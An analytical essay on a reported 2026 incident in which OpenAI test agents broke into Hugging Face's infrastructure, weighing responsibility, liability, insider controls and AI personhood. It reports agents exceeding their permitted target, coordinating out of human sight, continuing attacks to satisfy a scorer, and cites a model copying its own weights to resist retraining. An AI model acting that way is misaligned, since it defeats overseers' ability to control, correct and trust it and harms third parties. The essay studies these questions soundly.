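List and Pettit argue that to be responsible, an actor must also face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options and control which one it takes. The agents faced such a choice, and many recognised it. Some refused to join the attack, which suggests that the same model could have behaved differently. But holding the agents responsible would achieve very little, because most of their runs had ended before anyone at OpenAI connected them to the attack.

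OpenAI, by contrast, designed the test and can still be held accountable for it. It had not applied all the safeguards it uses for its public models. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

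OpenAI also missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the managers who handled a related incident in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI was therefore responsible for the agents' actions.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have had this problem. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models also got into the live systems of three organisations during cyber evaluations.

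### Reading intentions into a machine

Many critics reject describing AI systems as actors. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued that describing the agents as acting on their own deflects some of the blame from the company. He said that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and that the system had followed its instructions. Later investigations support his point about the safeguards, but not his claim that the system followed its instructions. The agents' instructions allowed them to attack a target program through one specified flaw, and the agents knew that Hugging Face was out of bounds.

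In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, goes further and says the models have no autonomy or intent. She says OpenAI finds it convenient to suggest otherwise because this lets it escape responsibility for neglecting basic engineering.

Her worry about excuses is reasonable, but a company can be fully responsible for something that has aims of its own. If a tiger escapes from a private zoo and mauls a neighbour, the keeper is generally liable even if he was careful, and holding him liable doesn't require denying that the tiger was hunting. The law is strict with keepers because a tiger pursues its own aims and is hard to control.

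The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) compares the agents to a virus, whose attack on a body is also complex and coordinated but involves no loyalty or fear. The comparison is a good reason not to attribute feelings to the agents, but a weaker reason not to attribute goals, because goals can be tested against behaviour. OpenAI found that some agents continued to attack Hugging Face days after they had the right answer, because they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. Agents that only wanted the answer should have stopped once they had it, but a goal of satisfying the scorer explains why these continued.

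Researchers at AISI, which ran the Zero Energy test, make a more careful version of the objection in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). The paper compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. One of the apes, a chimpanzee called Nim, seemed to make sentences in sign language. When his trainer, Herbert Terrace, studied the video recordings, he found that Nim was largely copying signs his teachers had just made. The paper argues that scheming researchers, like the ape researchers, attribute human traits too readily, rely on anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what they are looking for.

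The Hugging Face evidence avoids some of these weaknesses. It comes from more than a thousand agents, and the behaviour had real, unstaged consequences. But AI agents selected many of the anecdotes in the METR investigation, and METR warns that the summaries may make the agents seem more impressive than they were. OpenAI's repeat of the test also gives Summerfield and colleagues some support. If a different harness can make an attack 100 times less likely, the attack did not come from a fixed trait of the model. It is therefore safer to describe what a model tends to do in a particular harness and setting than what it wants.

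In the interview with Patel, Cotra bases her reply on how companies make these systems. Models first learn to imitate human text and pick up ideas such as sacrifice from it. They then go through reinforcement learning, whose whole purpose is to produce software that pursues goals creatively. She therefore thinks it would be silly not to talk about the agents' motives, although she considers their drives alien in many ways.

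Treating AI systems as too human can also make them look safer than they are. Patel had expected any conspiracy among AI agents to collapse, as human conspiracies often do, as soon as one member told a person about it. But hundreds of agents joined this conspiracy, and none told a person. He now compares such agents to ants, which cooperate far more than people do because they do not compete to reproduce individually. Developers could train AI agents to cooperate similarly by rewarding a group for its joint result.

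### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the App Store test, object for a different reason. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society greatly, but over decades, as organisations learn to use it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think talk of a separate intelligent species leads to bad policy. In their view, a system would have to work reliably in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, so people would notice a badly misaligned system early.

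*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* summarizes a later clarification that the normal-technology view is about how AI causes benefits and harms, not how large they will be. On this view, both arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so companies, customers and governments have many chances to step in.

The July intrusion is a difficult case for this claim. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no customer or regulator had a chance to refuse it. The harm came from testing, which is when developers are supposed to find out whether a model is safe. A defender of the claim could reply that giving thousands of agents tools and a connection to shared servers is a kind of deployment, whatever the company calls it. That is a sensible defense, but it means safety checks have to begin inside the laboratory.

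The incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of remedies fairly well, because most of the measures that would have prevented it were ordinary engineering, such as monitoring, isolation and paying attention to warnings. Their account is weakest for a system without an owner, which would have nobody to install the safeguards. Nobody has yet shown that such a system could support itself, so for now their account reasonably describes most AI agents.

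### Suing the maker

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. New EU rules apply this liability to software, including AI systems, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant has to show that the product was defective and that it caused the damage. If the technology makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant shows it is likely.

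These rules would be little use to Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under them and OpenAI never put its main model on the market. A negligence claim would fit better, because it depends on whether a company took reasonable care. OpenAI's missed warnings would matter a great deal there, since they suggest it could have foreseen the danger.

Criminal law fits worse. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, a note from the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the agents' actions would probably fall under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if a person had carried them out. But the act requires intent, and Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that no court has yet considered how to establish intent when a program causes an intrusion that no human directed. In August, a US appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a claim under the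 act against Perplexity, whose agents had accessed Amazon customers' accounts. Those agents were working for human users, so the ruling does not settle how to establish intent when no human is directing the program. Mishcon de Reya asks whether lawmakers should make it a crime to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently. A court would then have to examine only the state of mind of the people who released it.

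California already bars the excuse that worries Khlaaf. Since January 2026, defendants in civil cases there who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details of the incident, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works slowly and needs a defendant who can pay. The EU rules also exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a system kept itself running on such software, its victims might have nobody to sue, and even a successful lawsuit would not shut the system down.

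### Treating a model as an insider

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, as The Next Web reported. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model partway through a task.

The precautions companies take against their own staff also suit AI agents well, because a company can limit an agent's access without first settling whether the agent has intentions. A bank clerk can usually open only the accounts the job requires, a second person has to approve large transfers, and software records who did what. These precautions work against a thief, a careless clerk and an honest one whose password someone has stolen, so the bank doesn't have to know which it is dealing with.

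OpenAI responded to the July intrusion in much the same way. It has isolated risky work more strictly and clarified who can stop a run. If staff can't establish that nothing is wrong within 30 minutes of one of the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity.

Some of these precautions weaken when the insider is software. A second approval protects less when it comes from a copy of the same model, because the copies often share a weakness, which two clerks seldom do. Thirty minutes is also a long time for an agent that works much faster than a person. Above all, the method protects an organisation only from systems it runs itself, and cannot stop a system running on somebody else's computers.

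### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that legal duties should apply to AI agents themselves, and that developers should build agents that refuse illegal orders, particularly in high-stakes settings such as government. They worry about what they call AI henchmen. An official who wants to spy illegally on opponents today needs staff to do it, and some may refuse because they could go to prison. An agent that simply follows orders would remove this obstacle.

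This proposal treats an AI system as capable of breaking the law but gives it no rights. Enforcement would mostly target people, for instance by barring a government department from using agents that have not passed tests of obedience to the law. The proposal relies on models being able to read and apply ordinary legal language, which they do fairly well. Getting them to obey the law seems to be harder, since many of the July agents recognised that they were doing wrong and continued. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task turns out to be impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

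Some lawmakers want to rule out legal personhood for AI, which would let a system own property, make contracts and sue, as a company can. Idaho passed a law denying AI personhood in 2022, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also prevent AI systems from owning property or managing companies, and would keep responsibility with their owners and developers.

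Such laws make practical sense because if an AI system were a legal person, its owner could let it sign risky contracts and take the blame, leaving victims with a claim against a program that owned nothing. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), however, List tentatively argued that AI systems might one day qualify for limited legal personhood, as companies do. He would allow autonomous systems into high-stakes work only if they could reason about right and wrong, or if somebody had agreed to take on the liability.

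An AI system can be an actor even if no one recognizes it as a person. Navies plan around pirate crews without recognizing them as states. Whether a system should have rights is a separate question, which depends much more on whether it is conscious. People have a reason to protect a laboratory mouse because it can suffer, though no government has to deter it. An AI system might be dangerous enough to need deterring and yet have no experiences to protect.

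Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, sets aside whether AI is conscious and counts current reasoning models as emergent agents because they act to preserve themselves and respond to reasons. She would count future models with lasting memories and stable personalities as full agents. She argues that threatening such systems with retraining or deletion gives them a reason to hide their goals, and she proposes a social contract in which people and AI systems both gain from cooperating.

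Her evidence includes experiments in which Claude 3 Opus learned that training was about to change its values. In one setting, it tried to copy out its own weights 35% to 80% of the time when it had the chance, compared with 0.5% when it didn't know about the new training. This shows that a model can resist changes to its goals in some circumstances, but not that models generally value their own survival. The July agents that ended their own runs to help the others are a counterexample.

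The contract would also need to be enforceable against both sides. People could easily break their promises, since an AI system could not sue under laws like Idaho's. They would find it hard to check whether the system was keeping its promises, because a system with something to hide could behave well while anyone was watching.
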